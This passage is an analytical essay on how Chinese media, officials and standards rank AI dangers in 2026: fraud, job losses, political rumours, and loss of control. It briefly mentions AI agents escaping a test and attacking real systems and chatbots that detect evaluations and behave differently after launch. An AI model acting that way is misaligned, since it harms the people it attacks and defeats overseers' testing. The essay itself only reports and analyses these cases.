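The entry on Party media and K3 is uncertain, because a search could easily miss a short or deleted item. If Party media did ignore the incident, the blame argument would explain it, but so would ordinary news judgement. A model that looks up test answers is a smaller story than hundreds of agents breaking into a company. The British institute's objection also gave a careful editor a good reason to leave the story out.

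A better comparison would use an American incident as mild as K3's. The British tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that Cao Yuanlong described in *Guangming Daily* are closer in severity than the attack on Hugging Face. A central Party newspaper evidently found such misbehaviour by American models worth reporting. But one article is too little to show a double standard, and Cao's also covered the more serious cases.

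The argument does worse for commercial media. It predicted that their editors would avoid stories about a Chinese model out of control, but at least two outlets covered one in detail. Worry about blame may still explain the question mark and the reassurance about weaker Chinese models. Since K3 harmed nobody, we can't tell from the coverage what editors would do if a Chinese model attacked a hospital or a power company. Lorentzen's model suggests that control would be much tighter in that case, especially if it were the third or fourth such attack that year.

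### Platforms are powerful too

Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have lawyers, advertising budgets and government connections that swindlers lack, so platforms may not be the safe targets assumed so far. Either editors can criticise these companies anyway, in which case fear of powerful companies cannot be what keeps catastrophic risk out of the news, or they cannot, and blaming platforms is not an easy choice.

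Media criticism of platforms has a mixed record. Sixth Tone reported that two major companies promised to change their apps after *People* magazine's 2020 report on delivery riders, and that media pressure later helped to curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins. Such investigations were more likely to bring change when they suited regulators' wider plans. Chinese media seldom followed regulatory moves or major lawsuits against technology companies closely until officials had reached a decision, so editors may find it safest to criticise a platform once the government has begun to. At least one magazine did not wait, since *People* published its report a few months before the government's campaign against big internet companies reached its height.

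Criticism was more dangerous when it brought people together. In February 2021 Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider who had criticised the platform Ele.me in online videos and ran chat groups for thousands of other riders. They held him for almost a year. Chen and *People* had made similar complaints about the same industry, but only Chen had organised its workers. This fits King and colleagues' findings and suggests that giving workers a way to act together was riskier than naming the platform.

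Platforms can also interfere with news about themselves or their owners. In June 2020, the CAC suspended Weibo's trending list, citing interference with the discussion of a scandal involving an executive at Alibaba, which owned a large share of Weibo at the time. The regulator took the public's side in that case, but a journalist who writes about a platform's investor cannot count on such support, and the story may disappear from the list long before any official intervenes.

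Many of these platforms are now also AI champions. Alibaba runs shopping sites where sellers can post AI-generated pictures of goods, and it also develops Qwen, one of China's best-known families of AI models. An editor who blames Alibaba for fake pictures is supporting a consumer protection campaign, but one who blames it for a dangerous new Qwen model is criticising a national achievement. Alibaba's power alone cannot explain why one story would be riskier than the other, since both blame the same company. Any difference in risk has to come from what the government currently wants from Alibaba.

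That may already be changing for AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and told developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by their agents, The Straits Times reported. A Chinese company whose agent escapes may therefore have ignored official guidance. An editor could blame the company and side with the regulator, as editors side with the police in fraud stories. The first time the CAC publicly punishes a Chinese laboratory for an escaped agent will be a good test, because the story will involve both a domestic loss of control and a culprit whom the state condemns. If coverage depends on having someone safe to blame, Party media should report the case promptly and at length.

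## How do stability priorities rank the dangers of AI?

Editors may also prefer stories about fraud to stories about extinction because of stability maintenance, the Party-state's work of preventing unrest, protest and challenges to its rule. On this explanation, officials rank the dangers of AI by how soon each could turn people against one another or against the government, and news coverage follows that ranking. A fake video that could start a panic today would therefore rank above an AI that might kill everyone in ten years.

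Officials have published several lists of AI's dangers, and these show what they put first. Coverage of job losses is a harder test of the stability explanation, because a government worried about unrest should especially want to keep mass unemployment out of the news.

### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which gathers intelligence abroad and hunts for spies and subversion at home. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. A Bloomberg report, Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), describes it as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen listed six risks, which the financial news site 格隆汇 (Gelonghui, 2026) summarised in this order in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*:

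1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. **Cyberattacks.** New American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, make it much cheaper to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. **Leaked secrets.** Foreign spies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
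4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI hold others back with export controls and closed systems.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and misused personal data can spread bias and distrust, and the law has fallen behind.
6. **War.** AI is changing how armies gather intelligence and choose targets, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the essay never mentions human extinction. She thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that AI "could help humans tear society apart first". Her example was a simulated attack on WeChat, which more than a billion people use. Californian researchers used AI to build an attack that took over an account in seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Tencent, which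 owns WeChat, fixed the problem. Thorbecke suggested that the episode combined Chen's two top concerns, since whoever controls people's accounts can also spread rumours under their names.

Loss of control is not among the six risks either. Most of them involve a person or a foreign state using AI against China, as one would expect from a minister whose staff look for enemies. An AI that pursues its own goals doesn't fit easily into such a list.

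But Chen also left out fraud and lost jobs. His priorities could explain why newspapers write so much about political rumours, but not why an editor would run a story about a pensioner defrauded with a cloned voice. Fraud is mainly a matter for the police, who belong to a different ministry.

The CAC had given a very different list twelve days earlier, at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of risk, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was technical weaknesses, such as opaque reasoning. "Extreme loss of control" was second, with an evident reference to the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and attacked real systems. The third was AI agents that criminals can hijack. Misuse was fourth, and included harmful content, dangerous biological research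 and, last, falling demand for traditional labour. The fifth was "technological hegemony", including false test reports that smear other countries' models, which may refer to the dispute over Kimi K3.

Officials may list a risk near the top without considering it urgent. Wang seems to have started with risks inside the technology and worked outwards, as TC260's Framework does, so loss of control may have come second simply because it starts with a model's behaviour. But it was the only risk for which Wang asked for a high level of vigilance. An editor trying to follow official priorities in September 2026 could have chosen between a list with loss of control near the top and one without it. Each agency seems to have emphasised the dangers it deals with.

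### What chatbot makers have to test for

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard for generative AI security, expresses its priorities in numbers. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers public AI services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process that chatbots must complete before launch, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

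An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies must keep a bank of test questions and a library of keywords for catching forbidden content, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Example | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias against women or an ethnic group | 50 | 100 |
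| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Using someone's likeness without permission | 20 | No minimum |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 | No minimum |

Subversion is the first of the 31 risks. Harm to national security or the national image comes next, followed by separatism, which shares an entry with undermining social stability. False information is seventh. Using someone's likeness without permission, which many AI frauds involve, comes much further down.

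The bank must hold at least 2,000 test questions, and companies have to update it every month. At least 400 questions must cover socialist core values, 450 discrimination and 280 everything else. Those minimums total 1,130, so companies can choose the topics of the other 870. Regulators require as many test questions on sexism as on subversion, but twice as many keywords for subversion. The China Media Project argues that the standard puts political security first. That is true of the order of the list and the keyword requirements, but companies also have to do a lot of work on ordinary prejudice.

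Regulators require companies to have 500 questions that their chatbot must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. Public opinion guidance similarly requires Chinese newspapers to publish the approved account as well as leave out others.

The list of 31 risks covers the text and images a chatbot produces, which cannot in themselves cause unemployment or loss of control. The absence of those two risks from the list is therefore less significant than it seems.

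An earlier version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The 2025 standard no longer has the chapter that contained this warning. TC260 was still interested in these risks and put similar scenarios into its Framework in September 2024, but this moved them from a document that companies follow to get their products approved into general guidance. When officials check a chatbot against the 2025 standard, at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, but the standard has no comparable pass mark for honesty towards testers.

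### How official warnings become news

Official priorities reach editors mostly as material that is almost ready to publish, rather than as documents like a chatbot standard. After the Party magazine published Chen's essay, Caixin ran the text the same evening, Gelonghui reduced it to the six risks the next day, and a financial portal put that summary in its stock market section. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) followed in English two days later.

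Wang's briefing spread even faster. On the morning of 1 September, the technology site 钛媒体 published it at 11:12, the business outlet 界面 at 11:24 and 太原新闻网, a city news site in Shanxi province, at 11:36. All three used the state broadcaster's headline, which mentioned five kinds of risk without naming them. Anyone who read only the headline would not have known that the CAC was worried about loss of control.

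钛媒体 cut the briefing down to Wang's five main sentences. One of them included loss of control, but Wang had mentioned job losses only in the details, so the shortened version left them out. This reversed the usual pattern, in which Chinese media cover everyday harms more than catastrophic risks.

The police supply stories in the same way. In May 2023, police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. He had posted them through several accounts to earn money from clicks. The only AI company involved was American, and the announcement gave reporters a culprit, a motive, a method and an arrest, so they could write an article without calling anyone.

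Campaigns turn such cases into a series of news stories. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, with fabricated news among its targets. A campaign can produce an announcement, a list of banned practices, a count of deleted posts and a selection of typical cases, each of which can be reported separately. The labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 give reporters more to cover. The national standard on labelling AI-generated content covers both visible labels, such as a line of text on a picture, and hidden ones inside the file. An unlabelled AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened therefore breaks a specific rule, which a reporter can explain while telling readers what to look for.

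The state security ministry also addressed the public in July 2025, with a WeChat warning that the *Global Times* reported in *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). The ministry said hostile foreign forces had used deepfakes to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic, though the article gives no dates, places or names. It also said AI rumours do most damage just after a sensitive incident, when emotions are high and information is scarce. The ministry recommended vigilance, though faster independent reporting would be one way to address the lack of information.

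This steady supply of official crime stories probably explains much of the coverage of AI rumours. Editors seldom have to reprint these stories, but doing so is convenient. However, nobody has counted how many Chinese stories about AI rumours begin with an official notice.

The supply explains less about the shortage of stories on catastrophe. Wang's briefing reached commercial sites within minutes even though it warned of loss of control, so editors were willing to pass on such a warning once an official had given it. They may not need an official to give the warning first when they report foreign news. Cowhig's translation shows that the *Global Times* took its September report on extinction from the American news site Axios.

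### The hard case of lost jobs

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are well placed to protest together, and officials know this. In its 2025 warning, the state security ministry accused foreign actors of "weaponizing" labour disputes to destabilise Chinese society. If stability priorities decided what newspapers may cover, job losses should be among the least permitted subjects.

Yet Chinese media covered the subject widely on 23 October 2026, when the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "opinion" (a policy document) on AI and employment. Xinhua reported that it sets out 18 tasks, from creating new occupations to monitoring job losses, and Phoenix published the text. The opinion says employers should use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and officials should be cautious about how widely and how fast AI spreads in industries that employ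 many people. It also encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Officials who review certain AI projects must also assess the risk to jobs. Much of this is encouragement, and a company that lays people off without a buffer period has not necessarily broken any rule.

Editors presented the same document in different ways. Phoenix reported in its headline that the government would slow AI's displacement of jobs. The finance site 金融界 used almost the same words but put "Big news!" in front. The business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) instead emphasized new job opportunities in AI. The website of *China Youth Daily* reprinted a report from *The Paper* under a headline about AI's positive effects, such as creating jobs. All four headlines drew on official wording, so editors could alarm or reassure readers without departing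 from the text.

There is only weak evidence that the authorities allow stories about individual workers but discourage alarm about unemployment as a whole. On 6 November the Beijing news site 千龙网 (Qianlong, 2026) published the commentary *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* ("The response to AI's shock to employment must come 'a step early'"), which described the displacement of workers by AI as essentially technological unemployment. Wang had also spoken of falling demand for labour in general, and *People's Daily* had reported that most young respondents were worried about jobs and AI. The authorities may still accept general statements but not large figures for job losses. Xinhua's summary of the opinion contains no estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed or will destroy. The opinion calls for a monitoring and early warning system, so the government may soon have better figures, though it may not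 publish them.

In its document on jobs, the State Council emphasised reassurance. It put job creation first and did not address displacement until the sixth task. At the end, it told local officials to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a good social atmosphere for employment. Chinese policy documents often end with similar instructions about public opinion, so this one does not prove that officials were especially nervous about AI. But it fits the finding that Chinese newspapers emphasise job losses from AI less than British and American ones do.

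The remedy in these stories is retraining. In July the labour ministry had published a five-year plan with programmes to create AI jobs, help displaced workers change occupation and teach skills for AI, advanced manufacturing, and child and elder care, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. In Entman's terms, such a story has a problem and a solution but hardly any culprit. The worker has the wrong skills and the government offers a course, but nobody questions the employer's decision to buy the software. The October opinion is less one-sided, since it also includes promises to pay unemployment benefits on time and act against employers whose algorithms discriminate.

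Reassurance and retraining therefore explain the coverage better than a ban on general alarm does. Newspapers can report that AI is taking jobs as long as they present this as a policy problem the government is solving. The subject becomes dangerous when the unemployed organise to solve the problem themselves, which is also where the research on censorship would predict the limit.

This saves the stability explanation but risks making it untestable, because an explanation that fits both silence and publicity can fit almost anything unless it also rules something out. If this version is right, stories about AI and jobs should be common when the government announces a policy and rare when workers protest. If a Party newspaper sympathetically covered a strike against driverless taxis, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

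### Why the Party might fear uncontrollable AI most of all

There is a good case that a government focused on stability will care more about AI escaping control, although the argument so far has assumed it will care less. The Communist Party insists on supervising trade unions, churches, companies and the press because it distrusts any organised force outside its control. An AI agent that copied itself, ran thousands of accounts and wrote persuasive posts without anybody's orders would be such a force. It could do what Chen fears from hostile foreigners, with no person for the police to arrest.

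Censorship of chatbots also depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in public. A chatbot that detected the test, as some models already do, could answer all 2,000 questions perfectly and then answer differently after its launch, which would defeat the filing system. Censors therefore have a practical reason to care about AI deception, which foreign safety researchers worry about for other reasons.

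Official language has moved in this direction. Two days after Xi Jinping's July speech, Xinhua published a commentary under the slogan "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". Its reporters wrote that China was working to stop AI from escaping control and harming human welfare. They compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and noted that the amended Cybersecurity Law now covers AI.

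However, a government can fear something without wanting the public to read about it, as in the first weeks of COVID-19. If leaders fear uncontrollable AI, they may prefer that engineers and officials deal with it quietly, through standards and emergency plans. This would explain why version 3.0 of the Framework discusses loss of control at length while the public announcement leaves it out.

Officials also do not always mean the same thing by "control". China Daily reports that Chen wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stricter security reviews, faster legislation and more research on chips and basic software. A monitoring platform might detect an AI agent that had escaped. Chinese chips would protect the country from American export controls, but they would not make an AI running on them easier to control.

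Xi's speech may have made the subject easier to cover partly because it offered a remedy, much as retraining makes job losses easier to cover. But an official remedy was probably not enough by itself, because version 2.0 of the Framework had offered emergency measures ten months before the wave of stories about escaped agents.

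## Do faith in development and distrust of American warnings leave room for talk of catastrophe?

Chinese officials' remedies for AI that escapes control include safety tests, emergency plans and human approval for risky steps. A company can adopt all of these and still build a more powerful system next year. Chinese media seldom recommend slowing development itself.

Developmentalism, the view that growth is the first national task and the main answer to social problems, is easy to confuse with geopolitical distrust, the suspicion that American warnings serve American power or profits. Both give an editor a reason to dislike a call to stop AI, but geopolitical distrust does so only when the call comes from America.

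The loudest calls for a slowdown come from Americans, so faith in development and distrust of American warnings usually predict the same coverage. Their predictions would differ if a leading scientist in Beijing asked China's own laboratories to slow down, because faith in development would give newspapers a reason to ignore the request and distrust of Americans would not.

### From Deng Xiaoping to "AI Plus"

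Before Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978, the Cultural Revolution had closed schools and universities, and Mao Zedong's campaigns had persecuted scientists. Bequelin's essay on China and AI, *Shooting the Suns* (2026), describes how Deng reversed this. Deng wanted to modernise agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology, and treated science and technology as the driver of the other three. The Party, using a Marxist term, called technology a "productive force" in its own right.

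Over the next four decades the economy grew about a hundredfold, and most people could see the results in their own homes. The New York Times quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Delivery drones now fly over the grandmother's apartment.

Chinese people also learn an older lesson, that countries with weak technology get attacked. Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk, traces the saying "those who fall behind get beaten" to a 1931 speech by Stalin, which Mao adapted in 1956. Every Chinese pupil studies how the last imperial dynasty missed the industrial revolution and lost wars to Europeans and Japanese. In this version of history, too little technology has already caused a national catastrophe. A proposal to slow down AI can therefore sound like a proposal to let China fall behind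 again.

The present form of this policy is "AI Plus", a government plan of August 2025 to put AI into almost every part of life and work. The plan set targets for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to The New York Times. Officials hope that AI will help with unequal health care and an ageing workforce. If they are right, delaying AI would also harm people, such as a patient in a poor county who has to wait longer for a good diagnosis.

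People who see AI as the answer to social problems tend to blame any harm on a bad user, a badly made product or a missing rule rather than on the technology itself. After the Chinese video generator Seedance 2.0 alarmed Hollywood in early 2026, the director Jia Zhangke wrote, "What really matters is how people use technology." Fraud fits this view well, because police can arrest the swindler while everyone else keeps using the software. A terrorist who designs a virus with AI fits it too, although the result could be catastrophic. Loss of control over AI fits badly, because it can happen without anyone misusing the technology. Officials can still treat it as an engineering fault and ask for better safeguards, but they cannot easily accept the argument that nobody knows how to build those safeguards yet and companies should wait. Developmentalists therefore sort dangers less by severity than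 by whether the remedy allows development to continue.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times* and one of China's best-known commentators, took this reasoning further in September 2026. In a commentary on the news site Phoenix, he presented loss of control as a result of too little development, which would make wider use of AI the remedy. He wrote that American AI was a huge brain on a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and practical uses, and might make trouble because it was bored, while Chinese AI had plenty to do in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals.

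This diagnosis is poor, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in the middle of a test, not idle. An agent that works inside a power grid could also do far more damage than one in a laboratory. But Hu's commentary is good evidence that a developmentalist can still talk about loss of control. He even wrote that AI was becoming self-aware and showed signs of betraying humanity, which is further than many safety researchers would go.

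The government sometimes accepts a slower pace, but the caution in its October opinion on employment applies only to the use of AI. The opinion sets no limit on how capable companies may make their models.

### What opinion surveys ask

Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans are. The table combines figures Qian takes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, with results from a 2025 study in which the accounting firm KPMG and university researchers surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries.

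| What respondents said | Survey | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more beneficial than harmful | AI Index 2026 | More than 85 | Less than 45 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | KPMG 2025 | 69 | 35 |
| They are willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | KPMG 2025 | 73 | 52 |
| They use AI intentionally | KPMG 2025 | 88 | 48 |

The Chinese figures in the first two rows differ by more than 16 points, although the questions look similar. The surveys had different respondents, and the wording may also matter. Qian quotes a typical statement from such surveys, "AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks". A respondent reading that may think of a translation app, while the word "risks" is more likely to bring to mind a swindler or a lost job. A newspaper that reports either figure as "Chinese people's view of AI" hides this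 difference.

None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control. A respondent who has never heard that AI might escape human control could say that the benefits outweigh the risks, and so could one who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of it but expects AI to cure cancer. The answers to the benefit and trust questions therefore can't show whether the public considers such a disaster impossible or worries about it a good deal. The Jamestown Foundation's survey did include a question about misaligned AI as a cause of extinction, but its respondents were students at elite universities.

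Trust in the state could also raise the numbers. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones. Someone who relies on the government this way might rate the danger as low even after reading about an escaped AI agent, because they assume the government is already dealing with it.

### Catching the "last bus"

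Qian thinks foreigners misread these surveys because optimism and fear can produce the same answer. The argument begins with the 1990s, when the government exposed state factories to competition and let many shrink or close. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. They often lost much more than their wages, because state employers had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and schools.

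During the same years the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew rich. Many people concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present opportunity will never get another. Qian applies it to a series of crazes. People rushed to learn English around 2000 and coding in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones.

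On this reading, people may accept AI only because they feel they have no choice. Similarly, cashless payment is convenient, but a person who refuses it may be unable to pay in most shops. Qian also cites a survey in which 95 percent of respondents were willing to accept AI while 49 percent believed it would replace jobs. The two answers are consistent if people adopt AI because they think it threatens them.

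The history in Qian's essay is stronger than its link to the surveys. Nobody in the surveys Qian cites was asked whether they used AI out of fear, so the same percentages fit a simpler explanation from Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, who told The New York Times that people find AI useful now, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. But the *People's Daily* reported that most young respondents worried about jobs and AI, which suggests that unemployment does not feel remote to everybody. Qian allows that people can be both enthusiastic and afraid. Researchers could separate the two feelings by asking the same people whether they enjoy using AI, whether they would stop if their colleagues did, and what they expect to happen to their job.

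Even if Qian is right, the hidden fear is of everyday harms, namely unemployment and exclusion, rather than extinction. This fear may even make warnings of catastrophe harder to act on, because people who believe AI will advance regardless gain little from hearing that it might end in disaster. Qian contrasts this with America, where calls to regulate or pause AI reflect a belief that people can still steer the technology. China's laid-off workers had no such option in the 1990s, and official language still describes technological change as a trend to catch.

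### Reasons to distrust an American warning

Chinese writers had reason for suspicion well before September 2026, much of it from Anthropic, the American company whose leaders speak most often about catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the main controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Anthropic had already stopped selling its models to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

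In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible futures for 2028. In the one it preferred, America was 12 to 24 months ahead of China, partly because of tighter controls on chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) noted that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treated the paper as lobbying. Its reporters argued that Anthropic charged dozens of times more than DeepSeek and wanted Washington to weaken a cheaper rival.

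A month later *Science and Technology Daily* extended the suspicion to the word "safety". In June the US Commerce Department had put two Anthropic models under export control, and for a time no foreigner could use them. The commentator Hu Dingkun wrote that Washington justified such limits by citing safety, but that they really kept the best tools for Americans. Hu still ended by asking China and the United States to manage AI's risks together.

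American companies have also used China to argue against safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed regulation by arguing that the greatest risk was China winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise called a Chinese lead a bigger concern than safety or unemployment. A Chinese reader who follows American politics could reasonably doubt that Washington would ever accept the safety half of a bargain, even if Anthropic was sincere in proposing it.

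### Warnings and threats in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. The same day, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's model). The CIA's deputy director said private Chinese technology firms were legitimate targets for espionage. So within a few hours, Chinese editors received a warning about AI and several threats against Chinese AI.

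On the evening of 9 September, the *Global Times* website relayed the warning from VandeHei and Allen's Axios story, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Chinese version mentioned critics who thought AI companies were exaggerating to raise their valuations and obtain favourable rules. It then added Axios's impression, from months of conversations with employees, that the alarm was growing. It also explained "alignment" as keeping an AI's goals and behaviour in line with those of humans.

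An hour and a half after that report appeared on Phoenix, Hu Xijin published an angry commentary there on the accusations and the CIA. He also mentioned an American think tank's report that discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres.

On 10 September other outlets followed with reports on extinction. 财联社 (Cailian Press), a financial news service, listed estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity or civilisation, ranging from 10 to 25 percent (Dario Amodei) to more than 90 percent (the physicist Max Tegmark), but cautioned that these were personal guesses. 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), from a popular technology outlet, collected warnings from seven insiders in four days. It also reported that Coxon had left two months before receiving shares in Anthropic, so he no longer had a financial reason to exaggerate. *The Paper* ran a headline accusing American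 technology giants of gambling with human lives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down how fast they make AI more capable, so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. But Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation and protect American models from theft. He hoped these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

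A simple example shows why Amodei combined the two proposals. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones. If the Americans stop for a year and the Chinese do not, the Americans end up six months behind. If chip controls first widen the gap to 18 months, the Americans can stop for a year and still be six months ahead. An American who fears both runaway AI and Chinese power may find this plan sensible. To China's leaders, who have staked the country's future on AI, it looks like a request to stay behind.

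The *Global Times* replied on Sunday with a commentary that called the essay a Cold War script and an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. In a longer report on Monday 14 September, its English edition counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and published criticism from three specialists. Asked about the matter that day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

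A reporter returned to the subject on Tuesday and also asked about biological weapons. Guo now answered that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments should improve safeguards against loss of control, but he did not say whether China would slow down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that he cited version 3.0 of the Framework, released the day before. He also promised rules against "abuse and misuse", so his answer covered both the familiar frame of misuse and loss of control, which doesn't fit that frame.

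By the end of the month the two governments had set up a China-US AI Dialogue. Guo welcomed further exchanges through it, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

### Did the risk or the policy demand draw the hostility?

Official Chinese responses objected mostly to Anthropic's policy demand. Even the harshest, a *Global Times* commentary of 13 September, accepted that rapid progress in AI had brought a danger of losing control, and called it a problem for all humanity. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the commentary's claim that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". That is plausible, because a country with no say in the safety rules has little reason to follow them, but fewer chips might also mean fewer laboratories able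 to build dangerous systems.

The foreign ministry's Chinese wording is also easier to read as a complaint about fears of China than as a dismissal of fears about AI, which is how "fear-mongering" sounds in English. Guo spoke of spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), and the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the question was about American companies that described China's AI as a threat to the United States. However, Guo referred to threat narratives "of all kinds" and may have wanted to leave the target vague.

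Some reports also made the official reaction seem broader than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. But according to the *Global Times*, the ministry was responding to the accusations about distillation, some days before the essay was published.

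Hu Xijin separated the two questions most clearly in 胡锡进 (2026), *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the AI slowdown into a cage for China's AI"). He said he believed that Amodei wanted to reduce a risk of loss of control that was already imminent. He objected to the slowdown's other effects and reminded readers that Washington could use it for its own purposes. Trump gave him some support within two days by rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". If Washington adopted the chip controls without the slowdown, Amodei's plan would harm China and make nobody safer from runaway AI.

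Four American texts from 2026 show the same pattern:

| American text | Danger | What it asked Washington to do about China | Response in Chinese media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper, May | A Chinese lead in AI | Tighten chip controls | *Science and Technology Daily* called it lobbying |
| Article by Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, July | AI-assisted attacks, with China among the possible attackers | Act first and coordinate with allies | The *Global Times* website quoted a professor who compared him to a thief shouting "stop thief" |
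| Anthropic researchers' warnings, 8 September | AI kills everyone | Nothing, in the Chinese reports | Reports without attack |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | AI escapes control, and China takes the lead | Tighten chip controls | Attacks on the controls, agreement that the risk is real |

Four texts are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Coxon was a researcher almost unknown in China, while Amodei ran one of the world's most powerful AI companies and had the support of two rivals. The researchers also blamed American laboratories, which made their warning convenient for Chinese editors. That may explain its calm reception as much as any willingness to discuss extinction does.

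Some commentary was hostile to the idea of catastrophic risk itself. On 6 September, before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, 观察者网 published a column whose headline described AI's "Oppenheimer moment" as history repeating itself as farce. Liu Shaoshan of a robotics institute in Shenzhen, who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that technology companies had strong incentives to exaggerate AI's dangers, but added that long-term risks still deserved serious attention.

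Hu Xijin was least open to the risk when it concerned Chinese products. Western commentators had argued that China's open models were more likely to escape control because anyone can alter them. Hu called this utter nonsense and said it served Amodei's campaign, but gave no technical reply. He could have cited the argument of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that openness improves safety because outside researchers can look for flaws. But Wang Yiwei, the Renmin University professor who accused Sulmeyer, said in the same article that China should face the security risks of open models. Those risks exist regardless of any American businessman's motives, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

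A call for everyone to slow down, without any curbs on China, would be a better test. 财联社 came close to covering one on 10 September, when it reported without hostility that many researchers wanted a coordinated slowdown. But the news service was describing a debate about Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not ask whether DeepSeek should slow down too. The November *Qiushi* essay, which warned of a danger to human survival, did not ask for slower development either. Developmentalism can explain this omission, but distrust cannot easily do so, because the essay's warning did not come from an American.

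### The contest to define AI risk

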